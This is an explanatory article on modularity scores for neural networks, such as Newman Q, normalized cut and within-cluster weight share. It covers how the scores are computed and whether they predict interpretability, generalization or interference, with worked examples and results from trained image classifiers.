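# Whether measured modularity predicts interpretability, robustness or generalization in neural networks

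## Modularity scores and what they are asked to predict

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes the result on. A large network has billions of weights, and their values alone don't show what any of them is for. Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into groups of units, or modules, with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups.

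Engineers value modular systems because they can examine, repair and reuse one part without disturbing the rest. Many researchers expect similar benefits in neural networks. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, count robustness and fast adaptation to new problems among the advantages of modular design. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, hope that dividing a network into meaningful clusters will make it easier to interpret. Ordinary training has no explicit requirement to form modules, so researchers need a modularity score, which is any number that rates how modular a network is.

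Modularity scores take little computation, whereas interpretability, robustness and generalization take a lot of work to measure, and some of these properties have no agreed measure. A score that predicted them would therefore be a useful proxy, and perhaps a training target. Whether any score predicts them depends on the score, the property and what "predict" means.

### From a network to a graph

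The scores come from the study of graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In a weighted graph, each edge has a number for its strength. Filan and colleagues turn a fully connected network into a weighted graph by treating every unit as a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. The strength of the edge between two units in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel (the map that one filter produces). The strength of an edge is then the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the filter slice that links two channels.

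This conversion loses information. A weight of −3, which suppresses the next unit, becomes the same edge as a weight of 3, which excites it. The graph also omits the biases, which are constants that each unit adds to its sum. In addition, the graph can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. For example, many networks use units that pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling such a unit's bias and all its incoming weights, then halving its outgoing weights, changes the graph but not what the network computes.

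In *Analysis of weighted networks*, Newman gave the usual justification for applying graph measures to weighted edges. He replaced an edge of weight 3 with three parallel edges of weight 1, so that methods for unweighted graphs apply. A node's degree, normally the number of its edges, becomes the sum of their weights. Newman assumed that no weight is negative, which is one reason for taking the absolute values of neural network weights. He also warned that edge weights reveal communities only where they express closeness or similarity. Air traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo, for example, is heavy even though the cities are neither near each other nor alike. Similarly, a large weight in a neural network shows that one unit strongly affects another, but does not establish that the two serve the same function.

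### Three scores and one small network

A network might have two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, c and d, with weights of 3 on a–c and b–d and weights of 1 on a–d and b–c. The obvious grouping is then {a, c} and {b, d}.

Newman and Girvan introduced the best-known score, Newman modularity or Q, in 2004, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. They started from the share of edges that lie inside groups and saw that it fails alone: put every node into one group and the share is a perfect 1, which tells nobody anything. So they subtracted what chance would give:

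Q = Σ ( e(g) − a(g)² )

The sum runs over the groups g. Here e(g) is the share of all edge weight that lies inside group g, and a(g) is the share of all edge ends, counted by weight, that attach to nodes in g. If edges fell without regard to the groups, a share a(g)² would land inside g. *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015) gives an equivalent form that runs over pairs of nodes in the same group:

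Q = (1/2m) Σ ( A(i,j) − k(i)k(j)/2m )

A(i,j) is the weight between nodes i and j, k is a node's degree, and m is the total edge weight. In this version, "chance" means that every node keeps its total weight but has random partners. In the small network, 6 of the total weight of 8 lies inside the groups, a share of 0.75. Each group holds half of the edge ends, so the share expected by chance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and Q = 0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25.

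The chance term suits layered networks badly because it allows for edges between a and b, although units in the same layer never connect. *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018) points out that bipartite graphs, whose edges run only between two separate sets of nodes, need an amended term. A common amendment multiplies a group's share of the weight on the input side by its share on the output side. For the groups {a, c} and {b, d}, the result is still 0.25. But if both inputs are in one group and both outputs are in the other, the ordinary formula gives −0.5 and the amended one gives 0.

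The normalized cut, or n-cut, comes from image segmentation, and Filan and colleagues use it for neural networks. It adds up, over the groups, the weight that leaves a group divided by the total weight that touches it:

n-cut = Σ W(g) / vol(g)

W(g) is the weight of the edges from g to the rest of the graph, and vol(g) is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in g. A lower n-cut means a more modular graph. In the example, each group has a volume of 8 and edges of total weight 2 to the other group, so n-cut = 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Filan and colleagues also interpret n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick one of the k groups at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to it, with heavier edges more likely, the chance that the edge leaves the group is n-cut divided by k, here one in four. N-cuts for different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable. Random groups of equal volume have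 an n-cut of about k − 1, which is 1 for two groups and 11 for the twelve that Filan and colleagues normally use.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, work with a simpler quantity, which they call clusterability and which is the within-cluster weight share, C. It applies to the weights w of a single layer whose input and output units already have assigned groups:

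C = (sum of w² inside groups) / (sum of all w²)

In the example, C is (9 + 9) / (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. C has no chance term, so readers have to work out the baseline themselves. With k equal groups and no structure, the baseline is 1/k, or 0.5 here. An advantage of C is that it is differentiable, so ordinary training methods can increase it.

One network thus scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. Different scales explain part of the gap, but the scores can also disagree about whether a network is modular at all. For example, a second network has two groups of three inputs and three outputs each. Every input has one connection of weight 3 to a different output in its own group and three connections of weight 1 to the outputs of the other group. Half of the weight stays inside the groups and half leaves, which is exactly the split expected by chance. But C squares the weights, so the few heavy connections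 inside the groups dominate the score.

| Score | More modular when | Chance level, two equal groups | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | higher | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| n-cut | lower | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | higher | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

By Q and n-cut this grouping of the second network is worthless. By C it is well above chance.

Q and n-cut agree here because the groups are equal. With k groups of equal volume, Q = 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k, so either number determines the other. With groups of very unequal volume, the two scores disagree. Filan and colleagues sometimes found n-cuts near zero, which would normally indicate strong modularity, in networks where small clumps of units were almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks because the n-cut reflected the clumps rather than the rest of the network. Q is also near zero for such a division, but for Q that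 means no modular structure. Q is low because, when nearly all the weight is in one group, nearly all of it would be expected there by chance.

### Finding the groups, and the shuffle test

Q and n-cut score a grouping of units, which researchers must find first. Checking every possible grouping is infeasible for all but very small networks, so they use approximate methods. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering. They build a matrix called the normalized Laplacian from the graph and compute its first k eigenvectors, which give each unit a position in a space where strongly connected units tend to lie close together. They then use k-means, a standard algorithm, to group the positions into k clusters. A published score therefore depends on the search method and the choice of k as well as the network.

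Searching for the grouping with the highest Q also inflates the score. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that graphs with edges placed at random can have a high Q. Some regions are slightly denser by chance, and a search over the enormous number of possible groupings can find one that fits those regions. Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong communities typically have a Q between 0.3 and 0.7, but a value in that range is weak evidence of communities by itself. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) accepts a maximum of Q as meaningful only if it is appreciably larger than the maximum for a random graph of the same size.

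A network with a few large weights and many near zero may cluster well however its weights are arranged, so Filan and colleagues compare each trained network with shuffled copies. They randomly rearrange the weights within each layer, find clusters in the shuffled copy and compute its n-cut. For their smaller networks, they use fifty copies. The p-value is roughly the share of copies that cluster at least as well as the original, and the Z-score is the distance of the original's n-cut from the copies' average in standard deviations. They call a low n-cut "absolute clusterability" and an n-cut lower than that of the shuffled copies "relative clusterability".

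In the four-unit example, two weights of 3 and two of 1 can fill the four positions in six ways. One is the original, and another puts the heavy weights on a–d and b–c, which clusters equally well as {a, d} and {b, c}. In the other four, both heavy weights meet at a single input or a single output, and the best n-cut for two groups rises to about 1.07. Two of the six arrangements therefore match the original's n-cut, so p = 1/3 and the Z-score is about −1.4. This is far from significant even though no arrangement of these weights has a lower n-cut, so very small networks cannot reach significance on this test. With fifty shuffles of a larger network, the lowest possible p-value is just under 0.02.

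Shuffling keeps the set of weights in each layer but not the total weight of each unit. A network might therefore score as more modular than its shuffled copies partly because training has made some units much more heavily connected than others. *When are networks truly modular?* recommends a stricter comparison, with random networks that have the same degree distribution. Even if a network scores higher than those, this shows only that its weights are not arranged at random.

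### Structure, function and a third meaning

When applied to weights, all the scores above measure structural modularity, which is calculated from the connections alone. Functional specialization is the degree to which a group of units serves one subtask and not others. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, find no universally agreed definition of modularity and list the autonomy of modules and their functional specialization as separate properties.

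The small network shows that structural and functional modules can differ. If inputs a and b always carry the same signal, outputs c and d are identical and the two groups perform the same function, yet Q is still 0.25. Units with distinct functions may also be heavily connected, because they may need to exchange a lot of information. In Lange and colleagues' example from vision, knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered scene, and knowing where it is helps to identify it. They consider the relation between structural and functional modules unclear.

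Researchers test for specialization with ablation. They switch off units or groups in a working network, commonly by setting their output to zero, and see which abilities suffer. Golechha and colleagues do this in two ways. They switch off one group and leave the others running; if the network can no longer recognize trucks, the group was necessary for that task. They also switch off everything except that group; if the network still recognizes trucks, the group was sufficient. A specialized group should matter a great deal for its own subtask and little for the rest. However, the later layers may never have received a zero from those units in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input.

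Researchers also compute Q on graphs that do not come from weights. Lange and colleagues link units that respond similarly to inputs or affect the output similarly. Their Q therefore measures how strongly units cluster by similarity, and they doubt whether a chance model built for random connections is appropriate for this measure.

"Modularity" can also describe how a layer groups its inputs, rather than how its units are grouped. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes a layer's activity as a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit. "Instance-graph" modularity compares the rows. *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) applies the formula for Q to a graph whose nodes are inputs, such as images, grouped by class label. A high value means that the layer represents images of one class alike and keeps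 the classes apart. *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity* (2021) also uses modularity to measure class separation. A layer can separate cats from trucks perfectly even if every unit helps represent both, so findings about this measure are not evidence about modules of units.

### The outcomes

Advocates of modularity hope that it will bring four benefits, and each needs a measure of its own.

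The first is ease of circuit analysis. A circuit is the part of a network that suffices for a given behaviour, such as recognizing one kind of object. To explain the behaviour, analysts try to isolate its circuit and trace how signals pass through it. Golechha and colleagues measure effective circuit size by removing connections one after another wherever the behaviour does not need them, then dividing the number of parameters left by the number in the whole model. They treat a reduction in circuit size as a proxy for interpretability. This is fair, because a smaller circuit leaves less to trace, but it makes the modularity score a proxy for a proxy, since even a small circuit still has to be explained.

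Superposition is a large part of the difficulty. It means that a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons, or units. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature corresponds to a direction in the plane of their joint activity, with 120 degrees between the directions. Turning on one feature then shifts the reading of each of the others by minus one half, which a later unit can ignore by cutting off negative values. This works well as long as the features seldom occur together. However, a single neuron takes part in several features, so switching it off damages all of them. Superposition also limits what a modularity score can detect, because dividing neurons into groups cannot separate two features that share the same neurons.

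Out-of-distribution performance is accuracy on kinds of input absent from the training data. An experimenter might train a network on photographs and test it on sketches, or train it on some combinations of shape and colour and test it on others. Some studies report accuracy on the new inputs, and others report how far it drops from accuracy on the familiar ones. The drop alone can be misleading, because a network that falls from 70 to 65 per cent has a smaller drop than one that falls from 95 to 85 but is less accurate on both kinds of input.

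Interference is the loss of performance on an old task caused by learning a new one. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. To measure interference, they train a network on task A, record its accuracy, train it on task B and test it on A again. If accuracy on A falls from 95 to 60 per cent, the interference is 35 percentage points. They must also report accuracy on task B, because a network that cannot learn new tasks will show no interference.

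Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors. The experimenter sets a limit, such as the most that any pixel may change, and an algorithm searches within it for an alteration that makes the network fail. The measured accuracy depends on how good the search is, because a weak search makes a fragile network look robust.

### When a score predicts an outcome

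"Predicts" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The weakest sense of prediction is correlation, meaning that networks with better modularity scores also tend to do better on the outcome. This is easy to test, but the result is easy to misread. Filan and colleagues found that dropout, which turns off random units during training, lowers n-cut in fully connected networks, as does pruning, which deletes connections. If a collection includes networks trained in different ways, the score partly reflects how each one was trained, and the training method may affect the outcome through something other than modularity.

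A matched comparison deals with that problem by testing whether the correlation persists among networks of the same size, accuracy, sparsity (the share of weights that are zero) and training recipe, or after a statistical adjustment for those differences. If it disappears, an engineer who already knows the recipe and the sparsity learns nothing from the score. However, networks that differ only in their random starting weights may have nearly the same score, which makes a real effect hard to detect.

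The most demanding test is intervention, in which researchers raise the score by adding a term for it to the training objective or by starting from clustered weights. They then check whether the outcome is better than in a control network trained without the change. A score that predicts the outcome in a matched comparison can still fail this test, because optimization raises the score in whatever way is easiest. Lange and colleagues found that dropout increased Q by turning units into near-copies of one another, which they say has little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module. A fair test therefore needs a control network of equal accuracy, and ideally a second that lost as many connections without regard to groups, since any benefit might otherwise come from having fewer connections rather than from modules.

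Passing a stronger test does not imply passing the weaker ones. For example, deliberately raising modularity might help even if ordinary networks vary too little in modularity for any correlation to show. Which test matters depends on the use. A correlation is enough for someone choosing which of several finished models to analyse first, provided the models resemble those in the study. A developer who wants to train for modularity as a safety measure needs evidence that deliberately raising it works.

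## Theoretical arguments that modularity should help

In theory, modularity should help in two ways. A network would be easier to inspect if people could study its parts separately, and it should need fewer examples to learn a task if its parts match the parts of that task.

### The alignment argument

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend, partly by looking inside trained networks for unwanted abilities or goals and removing them. Nobody can trace every signal in a large network. Golechha and colleagues propose splitting a model's computation into modules and interpreting each in isolation, which they consider feasible only if the modules interact very little. The argument is that if modules interact weakly, researchers can understand and test each one alone, remove one without disturbing the rest, and combine their accounts of the modules into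 an account of the whole network.

Modularity could greatly reduce the number of tests needed to check a network. Suppose two modules each have 1,000 states worth testing. If they don't interact, 2,000 tests cover both, compared with a million combinations if they do.

A structural score measures only how strong the connections between groups are, so every further step of the argument needs a premise that the score does not establish.

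The premise that weak connections mean weak interaction can fail, because the signal that passes along a connection is the weight multiplied by the sending unit's activity, and many small signals add up. Suppose a unit receives one connection of weight 3 from its own group and 100 connections of weight 0.1 from another group. The within-cluster weight share, C, squares the weights, so it is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Yet if every sending unit has an activity of 1, the unit's own group contributes 3 and the other group contributes 10. Newman modularity and n-cut would detect the problem here because they do not square the weights, but they would still miss a strong signal sent over a single weak connection by a unit with very high activity.

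The interaction also has to be weak on the inputs that matter. Weights are the same for every input but activity varies, so two groups that have little effect on each other on ordinary inputs may affect each other strongly on rare ones. This is a particular problem for alignment, because inspection is supposed to catch failures that appear only in unusual circumstances.

Each part also has to be easier to understand than the whole. It will certainly be smaller. If a layer's inputs and outputs are divided equally among four groups, with no weights between groups, each group has a sixteenth of the weights of a dense layer, in which every input connects to every output. But a sixteenth of a billion weights is still 62.5 million, and superposition can make the neurons inside one group as hard to interpret as before.

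Removing an unwanted ability by deleting a module requires modules to be functionally specialized as well as separate. If two modules can both perform the task, deleting one leaves the ability in place. The weights alone don't show whether modules are specialized, and Golechha and colleagues mostly failed to obtain specialization when they trained networks to be modular.

Finally, the separate accounts of the modules have to combine into an account of the whole network. Golechha and colleagues point out that a module can span several layers only if the output units of a group in one weight matrix are the input units of the same group in the next. Otherwise the next layer redistributes the signals that the previous layer kept apart. Even when the groups match, a later part of the network has to combine their outputs. If it only adds them, the analyst can add the accounts too. If a later unit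 responds only when both groups are active, the network's behaviour includes an interaction that neither group's account covers.

### Do modular layers have fewer linear regions?

Golechha and colleagues also give two mathematical reasons to expect modular layers to be simpler. Both involve counting something in each module and adding the counts.

Their first count applies to networks of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. As long as the same units are on, each output is a linear function of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. When a unit switches on or off, the function changes. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into polytopes, which are regions with flat boundaries, each with its own linear function. A layer of n units has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Multiplying these limits across layers gives an upper limit on the number of regions for the whole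 network.

For a layer with k modules of n₁, …, nₖ units, Golechha and colleagues replace the factor 2ⁿ with the sum 2^n₁ + … + 2^nₖ. They conclude that modularity makes the network's function substantially simpler but somewhat limits what the network can express.

The modules' pattern counts must be multiplied, not added, because any pattern in one module can occur with any pattern in another, as long as the modules have separate inputs that vary freely. Two rooms with four light switches each have 16 × 16 = 256 possible settings, not 16 + 16 = 32. The product 2^n₁ × … × 2^nₖ equals 2ⁿ, so the upper limit on the number of patterns is the same for a modular layer as for a dense one.

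That limit is crude, so an exact count for a single layer is more informative. Each unit switches along a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Without biases, every hyperplane passes through the origin. If n of them are in general position, meaning that they do not meet in any specially aligned way, they divide a space of d dimensions into this many regions:

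R = 2 × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1) ]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A module with 2 inputs and 4 units has 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 regions, so two such modules have 8 × 8 = 64. Adding the modules' regions would give only 16. A dense layer with 4 inputs and 8 units has 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128. The table extends the comparison to other sizes and to layers with biases, for which a similar formula holds. Each dense layer has as many inputs and units as the two modules combined.

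| Each of the two modules | Biases | Dense layer | Modular layer | Sum over modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 4 units | no | 128 | 64 | 16 |
| 2 inputs, 4 units | yes | 163 | 121 | 22 |
| 2 inputs, 50 units | no | 323,600 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 2 inputs, 50 units | yes | 4,087,976 | 1,628,176 | 2,552 |
| 4 inputs, 4 units | either | 256 | 256 | 32 |

A modular layer can have fewer regions, sometimes many fewer, but never as few as the sum. Modularity does not reduce the number of regions when no module has more units than inputs.

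The reduction also depends on the weights between modules being exactly zero. In the smallest example, almost any set of nonzero weights between the modules, however small, puts the eight hyperplanes in general position and brings the number of regions back to 128. When these weights are small, the additional regions are thin and may hardly matter in practice. But a network with a C of 0.99 can have as many regions as a dense one, so the region count is no reason to expect a benefit that grows gradually with C.

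Adding the modules' region counts gives the number of formulas an analyst must write down. Two modules with eight regions each need 16 formulas, which together describe the layer's behaviour in all 64 regions. If the network then adds the modules' outputs, this short description remains complete. If it instead passes them to another ReLU unit that takes input from both modules, that unit may behave differently in each of the 64 regions, and the short description may no longer be enough. The alignment argument already depended on the same condition, that the accounts of separate modules can be combined.

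### Do they have room for fewer features?

The second count concerns the features that a layer can hold in superposition. They disturb one another little if their directions are nearly orthogonal, or close to right angles. Golechha and colleagues estimate how many such directions fit into a layer with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about moving points into a space of fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. With n dimensions and a tolerated distortion of ε, there is room for m nearly orthogonal directions if

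m < e^(ε²n/8)

The number therefore grows exponentially with the number of units. For a layer split into modules of n₁, …, nₖ units, Golechha and colleagues again add the modules' numbers, so the total, leaving out constants, is e^n₁ + … + e^nₖ instead of e^(n₁ + … + nₖ). They infer that modularity would exponentially shrink the search space for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks used to find interpretable directions in a layer's activity.

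Addition is legitimate here only if every feature lies wholly inside one module. Removing the weights between modules does not ensure this. Suppose a layer has two modules of two units each, every unit passes on its own input unchanged, and the previous layer represents a feature by activating the first unit of both modules. C is 1, its maximum, but the feature is still spread over both modules. More generally, if the weights within each module form an invertible matrix, so that no information is lost, every direction in the full space remains available. An analyst who searched the modules separately would find two halves of one feature and might not realize that they belong together.

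The ratio between these capacities also does not measure how much capacity a modular layer loses, because the lemma gives only a lower bound on how many directions fit, and the true maximum may be much higher. With ε = 0.5, the lemma guarantees room for about 8.9 million directions in a layer of 512 units, but only about 55 in each of four 128-unit modules, or 218 in all. However, a 128-dimensional space has room for 128 directions at right angles, so the four modules can hold at least 512.

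A weaker argument still holds. If a network kept each feature within one module, features in different modules could not share neurons, and searching each module separately would miss nothing. Researchers would have to check this condition in the network's activity, because no score computed from the weights can establish it.

### How many examples a modular network needs

Many functions fit any finite set of training examples, and an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of them to others. In the MIT master's thesis *Towards More Generalizable Neural Networks via Modularity*, Boopathy (2022) measures the difficulty of generalizing on a task by the information content of the inductive biases needed to solve it. On this measure, difficulty depends heavily on how many dimensions the learner must generalize across, and Boopathy argues that modularity is a powerful inductive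 bias.

A simple case shows why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose a quantity depends on three settings with ten levels each. A learner that knows nothing else has to learn a value for each of 1,000 combinations. If it knows that the quantity is a sum of three contributions, one for each setting, it has only 28 independent numbers to find (3 × 10, minus 2, because constants can move between contributions without changing the sum). With ten settings, there are ten billion combinations and 91 independent numbers.

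Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, prove results of this kind for a simplified network. They assume the task is modular. Each module receives a projection of the input onto a small number of dimensions, b, and the network adds the modules' outputs. They also assume the network is linear in its parameters, so its output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, and training changes only the weights. In ordinary networks, training also changes the functions that the hidden units compute.

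Under these assumptions, the number of examples a nonmodular network needs grows exponentially with m, the number of dimensions along which the input varies. Boopathy and colleagues describe the number a modular network needs as independent of m.

The formula for the modular network's error is independent of m only when dn > p, where n is the number of examples, d the number of outputs and p the number of trainable parameters. The proof also assumes that p > mb, so n must exceed mb/d. With one output and b = 2, the formula without m applies only above 200 examples for a task of 100 dimensions, and only above 2,000 for a task of 1,000 dimensions. The data requirement therefore still rises roughly in proportion to m, as it does in the example with the settings, though this is much slower than exponential growth.

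The experiments also support modular architecture itself less than the theorems suggest. On a sine-wave fitting task, an ordinary modular network did worse than a nonmodular one. The advantage came with a new learning rule that Boopathy and colleagues designed to exploit the task's modular structure, because each module had to receive the right part of the problem. In a second task, each input combined several pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the network had to classify all of them. The modules shared their weights, so a single input trained the same module several times. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reusing one module rather than from keeping modules separate.

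### When modules specialize

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) examine what it takes for modules to receive the right parts. They study systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" will probably understand "brown cat".

Their simplest example has eight objects, each large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The input gives an object's three features and a label unique to that object. Some outputs depend only on the features, and others are unique to each object. A network can produce the feature-dependent outputs either by using the features, which will work for objects it has never seen, or by memorizing the answer for each label, which will not.

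Jarvis and colleagues call a network systematic if it finds the part of the task with the lower rank and learns it separately, where rank is the number of independent patterns in the data. The features alone have rank 3, but the labels raise the rank of the whole dataset to 8. A linear network that learns from the features alone therefore needs three independent examples, while one that must learn the whole mapping needs all eight. Three objects drawn at random have a 57 per cent chance of being independent, because the draw fails only if two of them are opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. Four objects have a 91 per cent chance of including three independent ones, and five always include them.

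Jarvis and colleagues then calculate exactly what linear networks with one hidden layer learn by gradient descent from small random weights. Such networks have no ReLU units, so they can compute only linear functions, but they still learn in distinct stages, as deeper networks often do. The analysis compares three designs:

- A dense network never becomes fully systematic on any dataset of this family, although its weights could represent a systematic solution. The strand of learning that connects features to feature-dependent outputs also involves the labels.
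- A network with a separate hidden layer for each kind of output, but with all inputs going to both, is not systematic either, because labels still influence the feature-dependent outputs.
- A network that also separates the inputs, so that one module receives only features and the other only labels, is systematic.

"Never" is a strict word here, because Jarvis and colleagues count any influence of the labels as a failure. Their equations also show how large that influence is. For the feature-dependent outputs, the strength of the mapping from the labels divided by the strength of the mapping from the features is

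√(k r² / 2ⁿ)

where n is the number of features, k the number of copies of the labels in the input and r the strength of the labels. With three features and one set of labels of strength 1, the ratio is 0.35. With ten features it is 0.03, provided that the network trains on all 1,024 objects. A dense network can therefore be close to systematic when examples are plentiful and labels are faint. The ratio is the same for the network that separates only its outputs, so that design does not reduce the relative influence of the labels at all.

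The damage is much greater with few examples and strong labels. Jarvis and colleagues trained linear networks on three of the eight objects. The networks generalized to the other five when the data contained only features, but generalized poorly when the data also contained labels of strength 2, even on the outputs that depended only on features.

They also tested nonlinear networks on images of three handwritten digits side by side. The networks had to identify each digit and also classify the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of 1,000 unrelated classes. In a dense convolutional network, the second task interfered with the first. A network with two parallel sets of convolutional layers, each with half the filters, learned to identify the digits with almost no error on training or test images. This supports the claim that shared hidden layers cause interference, but it does not test whether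 the inputs must be separated too, since both sets of layers received the same images.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that modules must be allocated perfectly. For example, a module meant for the colour red may learn to rely on a Ferrari logo if the two often appear together in its inputs. In their linear model, a module behaves like a dense network if it handles even some of the object-specific outputs along with the feature-dependent ones.

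This is a serious limitation for structural scores. An engineer could divide a network's outputs between two hidden streams correctly or at random. The streams would be equally separate either way, and a score based on connections could be equally good, but only the correct division would bring the benefit. The theory shows that modularity helps when the modules match the task, but not that trained networks have such modules. Boopathy and colleagues used a special learning rule to help the network find them, while Jarvis and colleagues fixed the division by hand and left open how a network could discover it.

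## Measurements of clusters in networks already trained

Theory does not settle whether ordinary training produces modules, or whether any such modules would match the parts of a task. Three groups of researchers have looked for clusters in trained image classifiers and tested some of what the clusters do.

### Which networks have clusters

Filan and colleagues trained three kinds of network. Their fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and learned to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They also trained small convolutional networks on the same datasets, and VGG networks, which are deeper convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10. They trained some networks with dropout and others with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2). Before and after pruning 90 per cent of the weights, they divided each network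 into twelve clusters and compared its n-cut with those of fifty shuffled copies.

The table gives averages over five networks for some of these conditions. A network passes the shuffle test if its n-cut is lower than that of every shuffled copy.

| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| | pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
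| | dropout, pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| | L1 penalty, pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | plain | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| | L2 penalty | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| | pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | plain | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| | dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| | dropout, pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Fully connected networks passed every time unless they had a weight penalty. Pruning lowered their n-cut by 1.14, but it also lowered that of their shuffled copies by 0.98, so most of the improvement came from having fewer connections. Dropout, by contrast, tripled the gap between the pruned networks and their shuffled copies, from 0.30 to 0.90.

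Convolutional networks gave much less consistent results. The small ones passed reliably only with an L2 penalty and no pruning, and the VGG networks only with both dropout and pruning. Some networks were far less modular than their shuffled copies, probably because when only a few weights are large, shuffling them breaks the graph into nearly separate pieces, whereas in a working network they must form connected paths from input to output.

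Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but the differences were often small. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.13, compared with 4.19 for its shuffled copies.

To test whether clusters reflect the parts of a task, Filan and colleagues put two narrow digits side by side in one image. In one version, both digits belonged to the same class, which the network had to name. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which it could do by processing each half separately and combining the results. The gap between pruned networks and their shuffled copies was 0.72 for the sums and only 0.11 for the matching digits. With clothing in place of digits, the gaps were 0.41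 and 0.35, and the networks that computed sums had a slightly worse n-cut. A task with separable parts made clusters more distinct, but not always by much.

### How strong the clusters are

A network can pass the shuffle test and still be only slightly modular. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It used four clusters and 320 shuffled copies. Pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 2.00, compared with 2.04 for their shuffled copies and 2.3 to 2.45 for untrained networks.

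Dividing n-cut by the number of clusters shows how monolithic these networks are, because it gives the average share of the weight attached to a cluster that leads out of it. That share is half in these networks. With twelve clusters, it is 74 per cent for a pruned MNIST network, 77 per cent for its shuffled copies and 70 per cent for a pruned network trained with dropout. The alignment argument requires modules that barely interact, but an analyst who studied one of these clusters alone would ignore most of its connections.

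Inception-V3, one of the ImageNet models, is an exception, with only 24 per cent of the weight leaving an average cluster. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, which is modular by design. Its shuffled copies score almost the same, so training contributed very little to the clustering.

The result also depends on the data. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* repeated the test with fully connected networks on a reduced, greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Nine of the ten networks trained with dropout passed, but only one of the ten trained without it did, and five of those ten were less modular than all of their shuffled copies.

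### Whether the clusters do anything

A low n-cut describes only a network's weights, so Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether the clusters also matter to what the network does. They divided the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet models into 32, then split any cluster that spanned several layers into one group per layer. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, to control for the possibility that ablating any group of that size would do as much damage.

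Hod and colleagues tested two properties of groups of units. Importance is the drop in test accuracy when the group is ablated. Coherence is the degree to which the group's units respond to related features of the input. The main test of coherence changes an image step by step until it drives the group's units as strongly as possible. The total response is weaker when the units detect unrelated features, because no single image can drive them all strongly. They also tested coherence with respect to classes, by measuring whether an ablation reduced accuracy on some classes much more than on others.

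For each network they report a Fisher statistic, based on how each group ranks against its 19 random counterparts. It averages 0.98 if the clusters are no better than random groups, and a few outstanding groups are enough to raise it. A separate effect measure describes the typical group, with a value above 1 meaning that it is more important or coherent than the average random group. If the effect is 1.2, removing the group reduces accuracy about 1.5 times as much as removing an average random group. If it is 0.68, the reduction is about half as large as for a random group.

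Hod and colleagues built clusters either from the weights or from correlations between the units' activities. The table shows the results of clustering whole networks, with the Fisher statistic first and the effect measure in brackets. A dash means that they give no result.

| Network | Importance, weights | Importance, activities | Coherence, weights | Coherence, activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
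| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 (1.12) | 1.46 (0.88) | 1.32 (1.00) | 1.34 (1.02) |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 (0.84) | 1.73 (1.08) | 1.10 (1.00) | 1.09 (0.93) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.68) | 1.40 (0.93) | 1.46 (0.87) | 2.34 (1.33) |
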